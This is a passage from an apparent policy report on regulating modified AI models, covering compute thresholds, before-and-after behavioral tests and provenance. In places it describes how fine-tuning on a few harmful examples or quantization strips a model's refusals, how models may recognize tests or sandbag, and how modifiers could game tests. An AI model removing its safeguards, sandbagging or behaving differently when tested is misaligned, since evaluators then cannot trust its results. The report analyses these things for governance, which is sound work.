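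The cumulative total can count the same training more than once when the parents are related. Both of C's parents descend from A's model, so each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost all of it in A's training run. Adding the two gives 6 × 10^24. Four such parents would give 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, even though nobody had done significant new training. It makes more sense to count A's training once, but the guidelines don't address shared ancestry.

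D distils C's model into a student with 5 billion parameters that another party has already trained, so D's modification is a change to the student. If the student was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and D's threshold is 10^23 FLOP. Training the student on a billion tokens of answers takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.01 percent of its original compute. Generating the answers takes another 10^20 FLOP, which would count only under the cumulative measure and only if D kept the answers private. Even then, D's share would be about 0.04 percent.

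If the Commission counted the teacher's training, A's 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as part of D's modification, D would exceed the threshold thirty times over. So would anyone who trained the same student on a single answer from C's model, which is a good reason to leave the teacher's training out. But the student may then have abilities that took far more compute to develop than its official total.

E rounds the weights and does no training, so E cannot cross a threshold based on training compute, even if the quantized model stops refusing harmful requests.

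Under the one-third rule, A therefore remains the only provider of a general-purpose model in the chain. Its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, and if A released it under a free and open-source license, A only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the Commission designates one of these models as posing systemic risk, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone from A to E to test for dangerous capabilities.

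### Thresholds in American law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have set its threshold for fine-tuning at a fixed amount of compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, questioning whether a law should rely on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

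The bill put smaller changes in a separate category, "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies with less fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning. The original developer's duty of care would have extended to these derivatives, whereas the one-third rule leaves open who is responsible for a model that someone has changed only slightly.

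SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to more data. Merging and quantization don't fit that definition, so a merged or quantized copy of a covered model would normally have been a derivative, however much its behavior changed. A student model distilled from a covered model is not a copy of it, so it would probably not have been a derivative unless its own training started from a copy of a covered model.

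A fixed threshold also becomes relatively stricter as base models grow. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is about 30 percent of the original compute for a model just above 10^26, which is close to the European share, but only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that fine-tuning seems to have counted only if the starting model was already covered. Someone could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, added 3 × 10^25, and ended up with an uncovered model that had used 1.2 × 10^26.

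California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This makes it hard for developers to escape the law by dividing training into stages. But if the original run also counts toward the total of a modifier who starts with someone else's frontier model, even a trivial change could make that modifier the developer of a frontier model.

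The consequences would usually be limited, because SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 also put their main duties on large frontier developers. A rule based on revenue protects hobbyists and puts duties on companies that can afford them. But revenue doesn't measure how much a modifier changed the model, so two companies could make the same modification and have very different duties.

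### A threshold of 15 percent

President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning toward the total only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, a threshold they tried to derive from evidence about how models improve.

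They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining", so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement. They measured improvement by the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. In data from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how to train language models efficiently, random variation in the loss had a standard deviation of about 1 percent. A fall of about 2 percent is therefore needed to be 95 percent confident that the improvement is real.

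Loss falls predictably as compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos used the approximation

new loss / old loss = (new compute / old compute)^(−0.15).

Setting the left side to 0.98, for a 2 percent fall, and solving for compute gives

new compute / old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144.

The smallest detectable improvement therefore takes 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15 percent. By the same formula, adding one third more compute, the European threshold, lowers the loss by about 4.2 percent, roughly twice the smallest detectable improvement.

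This at least gives a reason for a particular number, which the Commission does not. But the number depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 0.10 instead of 0.15, a 2 percent improvement would take 22 percent more compute, and if it were 0.05, 50 percent more. The number also depends on how noisy the measurements are. More precise measurements would detect a smaller improvement and so justify a lower threshold, even though the danger would be no greater.

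The derivation also assumes that the modifier continues the same kind of broad training. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can have a much larger effect on a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, including one trained for mathematics, all fine-tuned with less than 10 percent of the original compute. They also cite a report that one training method greatly improved performance on various tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of that compute. Their threshold is reasonable for general capabilities, which fine-tuning rarely changes much, but it is not designed to detect a single dangerous skill.

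The table compares the proposals for three base models. The first three threshold columns show how much compute a modifier would have to use to become a provider or the developer of a covered model. The last shows how much compute fine-tuning would have to use before it counted toward the total.

| Original compute (FLOP) | EU, original compute known | EU, original compute unknown | SB 1047 | 15 percent proposal |
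|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 (A's model) | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Does not apply | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| Just over 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

### Cursor and Kimi

When the Commission published its guidelines, it expected few modifications to meet the one-third criterion and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". A clear candidate for meeting it appeared within a year. In March 2026 Cursor, the company behind an AI coding tool since renamed Grok Build, released the model Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, and that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5.

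In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor's additional training used about three times as much compute as the base, or about nine times the European threshold. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 percent of the compute to additional training, which is 5.7 times the compute in the base and seventeen times the threshold.

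These figures may not use the Commission's definition of compute. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pre-training on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computation but does not update the weights, so the Commission might not count it unless the model poses systemic risk. Robinson's post also does not specify whether "compute" means operations, chip hours or money.

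Cursor is far above the threshold, though. If the base model accounts for 25 percent of the total compute, the threshold is 8.3 percent of the total, and Cursor contributed 75 percent. Even if eight-ninths of Cursor's compute did not count, the rest would still be about a third of the base model's compute, which is enough to meet the threshold. Composer 2.5 would meet it even if more than nine-tenths of Cursor's compute did not count.

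To be a provider under the AI Act, Cursor would have to exceed the threshold and act independently of Moonshot, and Composer would have to be a general-purpose model. Cursor describes Composer as specialized entirely in coding. The Commission treats code as text, but excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Composer can plan long projects, search the web and answer questions, so it is probably general enough. On independence, Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor therefore seems to be a customer rather than a developer working on Moonshot's behalf.

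In this case, the amount of compute was a good guide to the size of the change. Robinson attributed the large difference between Cursor's and Kimi's test results to Cursor's extra training. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally, rather than adding capability. Greater consistency alone would raise the model's average score but not its best result over many attempts. In its technical report, Cursor found that both rose, and concluded that the training had also widened the range of problems the model could solve.

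If someone used Composer to break into a computer system, it would be fair to expect both Cursor and Moonshot to have tested for that. But crossing the threshold would require Cursor to run such tests only if Kimi K2.5 or Composer itself counted as a systemic-risk model. Otherwise, Cursor would have to provide documentation of its changes, a copyright policy and a summary of its data.

### What compute thresholds do well

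A modifier can work out whether it will cross a compute threshold before it starts training. Training on this scale takes planning, so a company that reserves a thousand chips for three weeks knows roughly how many operations they will perform. A hobbyist who rents one chip for a day can be sure of staying far below the threshold for any model of A's size. Neither has to run difficult tests for dangerous knowledge or ask a lawyer what counts as a significant change.

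The threshold also exempts people who probably could not meet a provider's duties. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 percent as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. If the original model cost $100 million to train, even their 15 percent threshold would affect only those who could spend more than $15 million on a modification.

Compute is harder for outsiders to check. A model's weights do not record how much compute was used to train them, so a regulator has to rely on the modifier's estimate or obtain records from the modifier or its cloud provider. The public learned Cursor's share of the compute only because an executive volunteered it after users had discovered the connection to Kimi.

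### The weak link to harm

The compute used in a modification indicates roughly how much the model may have learned, but not what it learned or whether its safeguards still work. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests by training it on ten examples. If ten such examples contained 500 tokens each, training A's model on them once would take 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, about one two-billionth of A's training compute.

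| Modification | Compute as a share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples, on A's model | 0.00000005% | Refusals may largely disappear |
| Viral proteins put back (Maiwald and colleagues) | About 0.4% | The model recovers the missing knowledge |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | About 300% | Much better at coding |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | About 570% | Better still at coding |

Developers can also improve a model in ways that training compute barely reflects. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models performed as well as others trained with two and a half times as much compute. They suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to a factor of ten when a developer reuses an existing model. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual to run a model can make up for using about 100 times less to train it.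 A modifier could therefore make a model considerably more capable by having it work longer on each problem, without training it further.

A threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warns that developers may optimize their models to fall under a compute threshold without making them less dangerous. Under the one-third rule, a modifier could stay below the threshold by using a more efficient training method or by leaving part of the training to the next modifier in the chain.

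Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. B's harmless fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of technical data takes 20,000 times as much compute as one pass through the ten examples. Any threshold low enough to cover the person who removes the refusals would also cover B and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model of that size, unless the rule also depended on risk.

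## Tests that compare behavior before and after a change

A regulator can test a modified model's behavior instead of counting the operations used to modify it. Under a behavioral-delta test, a modifier becomes responsible if the model behaves much more dangerously after the change than before it, however little compute the change took. Removing a model's refusals with ten examples should fail such a test, and B's harmless fine-tuning should pass.

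### The parts of the test

A behavioral-delta test has five parts:

- a baseline model, such as A's original or the version that the modifier received
- a set of tests, such as a list of harmful requests
- a measure of the difference between the two models' results
- a tolerance, which is the largest difference without legal consequences
- a rule about who must run the test, and when

Let p₀ be the share of harmful requests that the baseline model answers and p₁ the share that the modified model answers. In the simplest version, the modifier becomes responsible if

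p₁ − p₀ > tolerance.

A modifier who raises the share of harmful answers from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would pass a test that tolerates an increase of half a percentage point but fail one that forbids doubling the rate. Lawmakers must also decide whether to count every large difference or only those that increase danger. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can change its behavior greatly, but few people would want to discourage it. When several people modify a model in turn, the choice of baseline determines whether the test counts their small changes together or separately.

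### How many prompts a test needs

Language models usually produce somewhat random answers, and any list of prompts is only a sample of what users might ask. A small difference between two models may therefore be due to chance. The usual approximation for the number of prompts needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, meaning that two equally safe models would appear to differ 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 1.5 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.024675 / 0.000025, or about 7,700 prompts for each model.

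| Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 640,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |

A few hundred prompts are enough to detect the complete removal of refusals but far too few to detect a modest rise in a rare behavior. Rare behaviors may matter most, since a model with millions of users can do a lot of harm even if only one answer in a thousand is harmful.

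The formula assumes that each model gets its own random sample of prompts. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed. In the best case, where the modified model fails on every prompt that the baseline failed on, plus some others, about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 1 to 1.5 percent. Grading errors increase the number needed. If the grader wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, the formula's number rises from 7,700 to about 14,000.

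Testing for many kinds of harm makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator checks 20 kinds separately at 5 percent significance, a modification with no real effect has about a 40 percent chance of seeming to increase at least one of them. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence for each kind, which raises the number of prompts needed to about 14,700 per kind for each model.

With 330 prompts, the number Qi and colleagues used, a modifier would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 1.5 percent. A rule that applies only when a test finds a significant increase therefore gives modifiers a reason to test as little as possible. A better rule would make the modifier show that any increase is probably below the tolerance, for example by requiring the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the increase to lie below it. Testing with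 fewer prompts would then lower the modifier's chance of passing. If the original and modified models both give harmful answers 1 percent of the time and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the modifier needs about 6,200 prompts for an 80 percent chance of passing.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

EU law has a similar rule, but it applies to AI systems rather than models. A system is a model plus the interface and other software through which people use it. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, it is meant to screen job applicants or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

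*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, explains when a third party who changes an AI system becomes its provider. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it affects either the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or its intended purpose. Under Article 25, a third party who makes such a change becomes the provider, and the modified system needs a new assessment. A third party also becomes the provider by giving a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, even without any technical change.

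In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, adds performance and attendance data, and installs a feature that analyzes video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The classification is less clear if the department only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, or only uses the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off. Either change could affect how the system treats different groups of applicants.

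Whether the retailer needs a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the vendor wrote the original one. The retailer can change settings freely if the vendor tested a wide range of them, but may have to pay for a new assessment if the vendor tested only one. CERRE points out that vendors can choose how to divide this burden before anyone modifies anything.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and passes its estimate to two others, which advise on anesthesia and watch for deterioration after surgery. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, as its provider had planned. But the other two systems were tested with the old estimates and may now work less well. A before-and-after test of the updated system alone would show an improvement and would not detect any decline in the other two.

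General EU product guidance lets a modifier skip tests of features that a change does not affect. This is sensible for a machine with a new handle, but it is risky for a language model because fine-tuning it on flawed code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will begin on December 2, 2027 for systems classified by use and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by product regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Even then, they will not directly cover the chain from A to E unless someone uses one of the models for a high-risk purpose. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no official baseline to compare them with.

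### Similarly safe models and pre-agreed changes

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has a more explicit comparison in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter covers only systemic-risk models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a safe reference model. The reference must normally have been through a full risk assessment with acceptable results, though models already on the market when the chapter came out can also qualify. The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk:

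1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other good reason to expect one.

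The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors. One benefit of meeting the conditions is that the company does not have to update its risk report every six months.

The numerical comparison covers capabilities but not refusals. A modifier who deliberately removed the refusals would still fail the test, because the missing safeguard is a known difference. Someone who quantized a model and unknowingly damaged its refusals might pass, since the model's capability scores would be the same or lower. A modifier may also be unable to use somebody else's model as the reference, because doing so requires all the information needed for a full risk assessment, not just the weights.

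The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the agreed methods. Other significant changes need a new application.

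The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

| Rule | Baseline | What is compared | Tolerance | Who makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system as first assessed | Compliance and intended purpose | Changes foreseen in the assessment | Whoever changes the system |
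| EU Code of Practice | A safe reference model | Capabilities, safeguards, ways to cause harm | No material increase in risk | The new model's provider |
| FDA change plan | The authorized device | Results of agreed tests | Limits set in the plan | The manufacturer |

Agreeing on changes in advance keeps people from choosing tests afterward, when they know which choice would suit them. It works best when one company controls the product. A cannot write a plan for the merge that C will make, but it could publish tests of its model in popular quantization formats, which could serve a similar purpose. A modifier would then have little left to test if it used a format that passed, but would have to supply new evidence if it used another.

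### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg propose a test for general-purpose models, called compute and consequence scanning, that keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds a structured risk scan. Unless extensive evidence shows otherwise, a modifier becomes a provider by either crossing the threshold or making a change that the scan links to major new risks.

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. The modifier considers how each failure could affect everyone involved. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive or fine-tuning it on well-chosen industrial data would normally raise no major concern, unlike connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency or fine-tuning it on hate speech.

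Hacker and Holweg considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial until thorough tests showed that the risks had not materially changed. They think this fits the AI Act's logic best but would burden many companies that lack the skills to run such tests. They also reject relying on compute alone, since a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. Their scan is a compromise that requires the modifier to think about the consequences but not always to measure them.

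The results for the chain differ greatly from those of the one-third rule. If E deliberately removes the refusals, E becomes a provider. D becomes one too, because Hacker and Holweg treat a distilled model as a new model. B's position depends on what its technical data contains. C is hard to classify because both of the models it merges look harmless, so a scan on paper would probably miss the danger. It would probably also miss the danger if E only quantizes the model. A forecast takes far fewer resources than a test but depends on what the forecaster knows.

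It is also unclear how the scan should treat mixed results. Hacker and Holweg say that a modification is substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. But they would make an exception for a modification that improves several kinds of safety and worsens only one, as long as the improvements matter most for the intended purpose. A medical model that invents fewer facts but gives better advice on making pathogens might qualify. Lawmakers should not let improvements elsewhere offset an increase in a severe risk.

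Hacker and Holweg would eventually like to lighten the duties that come with being a provider. At present, a modifier either takes on a provider's duties or has none under the rules for general-purpose models. They suggest requiring modifiers who make substantial changes to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Other modifiers would have to analyze the likely consequences and document their work, but not test the model. This would make a low threshold more tolerable, since modifiers who crossed it would face lighter duties than they do now.

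### Does a harmless base model clear its developer?

Hacker and Holweg also use before-and-after comparisons to decide who is at fault once harm has occurred. They recommend keeping a copy of the base model and giving it the same tests as the modified one. If the base model does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, the modification must be the cause, and only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable. Both may be liable if the modifier made an existing problem worse.

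Comparing a model's behavior before and after a change works well for behavior that a modifier has added. In one example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. If the base model never makes the accusation, it is reasonable to blame the new data.

Comparing behavior before and after a change works badly for latent capabilities. If developer A supplies dangerous knowledge and developer E removes the refusals, A's model passes only because of the safeguard that E removed, yet under this test E alone is liable. The comparison shows that E's act was a but-for cause of the dangerous behavior, but it doesn't rule out that A's was too, because nobody has tested how E's model would behave without A's contribution.

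A supporter could reply that E should bear the liability because A did its job by adding the safeguard. That may be right, but it is a judgment about what A owed to others, not a finding about causation. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for such judgments, since they would still hold an original developer liable in some cases for failing to warn about known limitations or guard against foreseeable misuse.

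Investigators can partly fix the test by adding a third model, a copy of the base model whose refusals they have disabled under controlled conditions.

| Base model as released | Base model without refusals | Modified model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | The modifier added the capability |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | The modifier released a latent capability |
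| Harmful | Harmful | Equally harmful | The behavior came with the base model |

The Code of Practice already requires something similar of the largest developers. They must try to bring out everything a model can do, including by fine-tuning it, with as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. A developer that has done this cannot credibly claim it had no way to find the latent capability.

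"Statistical significance" also needs a clearer definition here. A single harmful answer proves that a model's rate of harmful answers is above zero, so a court would have to decide what rate counts. A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts could still have a true rate of about 1 percent. Even after 7,700 prompts without one, the rate could still be about 0.04 percent.

These tests are impossible if the base model is no longer available. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit their original models. If a developer had not deposited one, courts would presume that the base model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise, for instance by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral party. This presumption would need new legislation.

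### The effect of skipping a training stage

The last developer to fine-tune a model can find the effect of that work by comparing the model with the version they started from. The effect of an earlier stage is harder to isolate because later training built on it. If three others trained the model after developer B, isolating B's contribution would ideally require repeating their training without B's stage, which may be too expensive.

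Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate the answer without retraining. They start with a score for the behavior of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a certain answer. The quantity they want is

effect of a stage = score of the final model − score it would have had if the stage had been skipped.

Training consists of many small updates to the weights. Consider one update, which moved the weights by an amount Δ. Had the developer skipped it, the next update would have started from weights that differed by Δ. That next update would also have been slightly different, because each one depends on the current weights. In the simplest kind of training, an update with learning rate η changes the gap from Δ to approximately

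(I − ηH)Δ,

where I leaves the gap unchanged and H, called the Hessian, is a table of how the direction of training responds to small changes in the weights. The researchers repeat this calculation for every later update to estimate the gap in the final weights. They then multiply it by the sensitivity of the score to each weight. Their full method also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and for weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero.

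Suppose a model has a single weight, and the skipped update would have raised it by 0.5. If each of three later updates shrinks the gap between the weight with and without the skipped update by 20 percent, the final gap is 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the skipped update's estimated effect on the score is 2 × 0.256 = 0.512.

The estimated effect of a stage is the sum of the effects of its updates. Most of the work is the same for every behavior, so investigators can do it once and reuse it for each new harmful output.

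The researchers checked the method by retraining models with certain stages left out. In a simple test, they removed every 4 from a set of handwritten digits, then inserted a single 4 partway through training. The method correctly identified that update as the one that helped the model most in recognizing a 4. In a more realistic test, they divided the training of a model that detects toxic comments into ten stages and looked for the stages that led it to associate toxicity with words about race, gender or religion. Skipping the three stages with the highest scores weakened the association, and skipping the two with negative scores strengthened it.

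They also trained models in three stages, each on different data, and compared the estimated effects with those found by retraining. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the real effects.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

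These results are good for a difficult problem, and in eight of the nine cases they beat an earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison. But a high correlation does not show that the estimates are the right size, which a court would need to know to divide damages.

Adding up the effects of separate updates can also be seriously misleading. When A's and E's stages are both necessary for a harm, each has an effect of 1, so the total is 2 for a single harm. When either B's data or F's data would be enough alone, each has an effect of 0. The method assumes that the model responds linearly to changes, which is reasonable for small changes but not for cases like these. The researchers' upper bound on the error grows with the square of the size of the changes and exponentially with the number of later updates. The estimates are therefore most trustworthy for short, late stages and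 least trustworthy for pre-training.

The biggest obstacle in a chain of independent developers is the need for records. To estimate B's effect on a later model, an investigator needs the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the settings throughout training, from B and from everyone who trained the model after B. Separate firms rarely share this information, and many modifiers never save it. In the researchers' tests, saving it added about 10 to 20 percent to training time for adapters for small language models, but made training one image model take five to six times as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing missing steps from saved copies of the model, with some loss of accuracy. They designed the method for a single sequence of updates, so it would need to be extended to cover C's merge or D's transfer to a different student model.

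The method may work best inside one company, for finding the stage that caused a problem. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating its scores as definitive evidence of anyone's fault, partly because a stage may reflect earlier choices by other people. Someone acting in bad faith could also evade detection. When the researchers scattered poisoned examples evenly through the training data, the method was worse at identifying the batches responsible.

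### Who chooses the tests

A modifier who can choose the tests can usually find some that show no change. They could easily choose such tests by accident, too. In Kadadekar's results, ten quantized versions refused many fewer requests than the originals but still wrote well, so a test of writing quality alone could have missed the change. A modifier could also train a model on the test questions until it refuses those and little else.

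A standard set of tests would help in comparing a model's behavior before and after a change. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the original developer test the base model under general conditions and publish the results, and that each modifier repeat the same tests before adding others suited to the model's new use. Publishing every question would make cheating easy, so a regulator or independent laboratory could keep some of them secret. Failing the tests is strong evidence of a problem. But even a good set will miss dangers that nobody has thought of, so passing should not protect a modifier who had other reasons to suspect a problem.

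### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test, or it may deliberately perform below its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code of Practice lists a model's ability to detect when it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk.

A modification can change how well a model recognizes tests, so the effect of that recognition may not cancel out when the two versions are compared. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time in ordinary use but only 1 percent of the time in tests, because it recognizes them. Someone quantizes it, and the new version is no more dangerous in use but can no longer recognize a test. Its measured rate rises to 5 percent, and the modifier is blamed for a problem the base model already had. A modification that makes the model better at recognizing tests could instead hide a real increase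 in danger.

Testers can write prompts that more closely resemble ordinary use, read the model's reasoning or examine its activations. The Code requires companies to use advanced methods to reduce the risk of deception during tests, and to monitor their models after release. People who have the model's weights can try most of these methods, but a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service normally sees only the answers, so the developer is much better placed to run the test.

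### The cost to small firms

Running the prompts takes little computation. If each of 7,700 prompts and its answer total 500 tokens, testing two models with 50 billion parameters each takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than 3 percent of what B used for fine-tuning. The rest of the testing is much more demanding, because someone must write good test questions, judge whether the answers would really help a criminal, and investigate suspicious results. Questions about biological weapons may also be too sensitive to give to every hobbyist.

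Modifiers already struggle with less demanding rules. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, describe a company that built chatbots on GPT-4 by changing only the instructions and connecting the chatbots to customers' documents. The company was unsure whether this made it a provider of the model and had trouble getting documentation from OpenAI. It concluded that it was not a provider but decided to keep technical records anyway. Endal and colleagues say modifiers can either take this cautious approach or assume they have duties only if the change clearly affects the model's behavior or risks, or crosses the compute threshold. The second option is cheaper but may be harder to defend if a regulator disagrees.

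Hacker and Holweg would let small firms rely on risk scans, codes of conduct and standard forms, but would not reduce their liability if something goes wrong. This is reasonable for minor changes, but a small firm can remove a model's safeguards as thoroughly as a large one. For severe risks, making the test cheaper makes more sense than waiving it. An original developer or public laboratory could run a standard test on request, so that modifiers would not need their own biologists and would never see the questions.

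The number of models also makes testing difficult. If the converter that published more than 26,000 quantized models tested each one with 7,700 prompts, it would have to run about 200 million prompts in total. It could do far less testing by relying on the original developers' tests of popular formats, but it would need to know which base model each file came from.

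## Tracing a model's descent

People need to know where a modified model came from before they can reuse its base model's safety tests, compare it with the original, or add up the compute that went into it. Provenance is evidence about which models a model descends from and who changed them. Developers can declare it, or investigators can infer it from the finished models.

### What developers declare

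The most common way to declare a model's parent is the base-model field on Hugging Face, which shows only what the uploader chose to enter. Wei and colleagues found usable links for 29 percent of their models, though some of the rest are base models with no parent to name. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) needed models with known parents for *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, and they treated this field as their most reliable evidence. Where it was empty, they used models' names, descriptions and weights.

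A modifier can explain in a model card what they did and why, but software cannot easily check prose. A bill of materials is a more systematic, machine-readable list that the software industry uses to record a program's components. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models. A model's list might identify its parents, datasets and training software. If someone finds a fault in A's model, anyone with such lists can search them for affected descendants. But if B leaves out a dataset and C copies B's list, C's list will omit the dataset too.

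A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, but it proves only that the holder of a particular key signed a particular file. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and signs that string with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, so A's signature can't be used to verify E's quantized file. Nor does a signature show who trained the model, on what data, or whether the model is safe.

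To connect the versions, each modifier could sign a statement that they made one file from another, giving both hashes and the method. An investigator could then follow the statements back from E to A. Each statement would prove what the modifier claimed, but not that the claim was true. Investigators can check some claims by repeating the work. Plain rounding and averaging give the same result every time, so anyone with the parent files can redo the step and compare hashes. But fine-tuning rarely produces an identical file twice, because tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers build up.

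### Licenses that should travel with a model

Some licenses require anyone who modifies a model to pass on their terms. The license for Google's Gemma models, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when a Gemma derivative's license changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms.

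More license terms disappear when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by using a permissive license. The researchers' prototype license checker could resolve 86.4 percent of the license conflicts in applications, so developers may be able to fix much of this problem easily.

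A license is weak evidence of a model's descent, because many unrelated models use the same one. It can matter more for blame, because if D's license left out a prohibition, E may never have seen it.

### A test that compares weights

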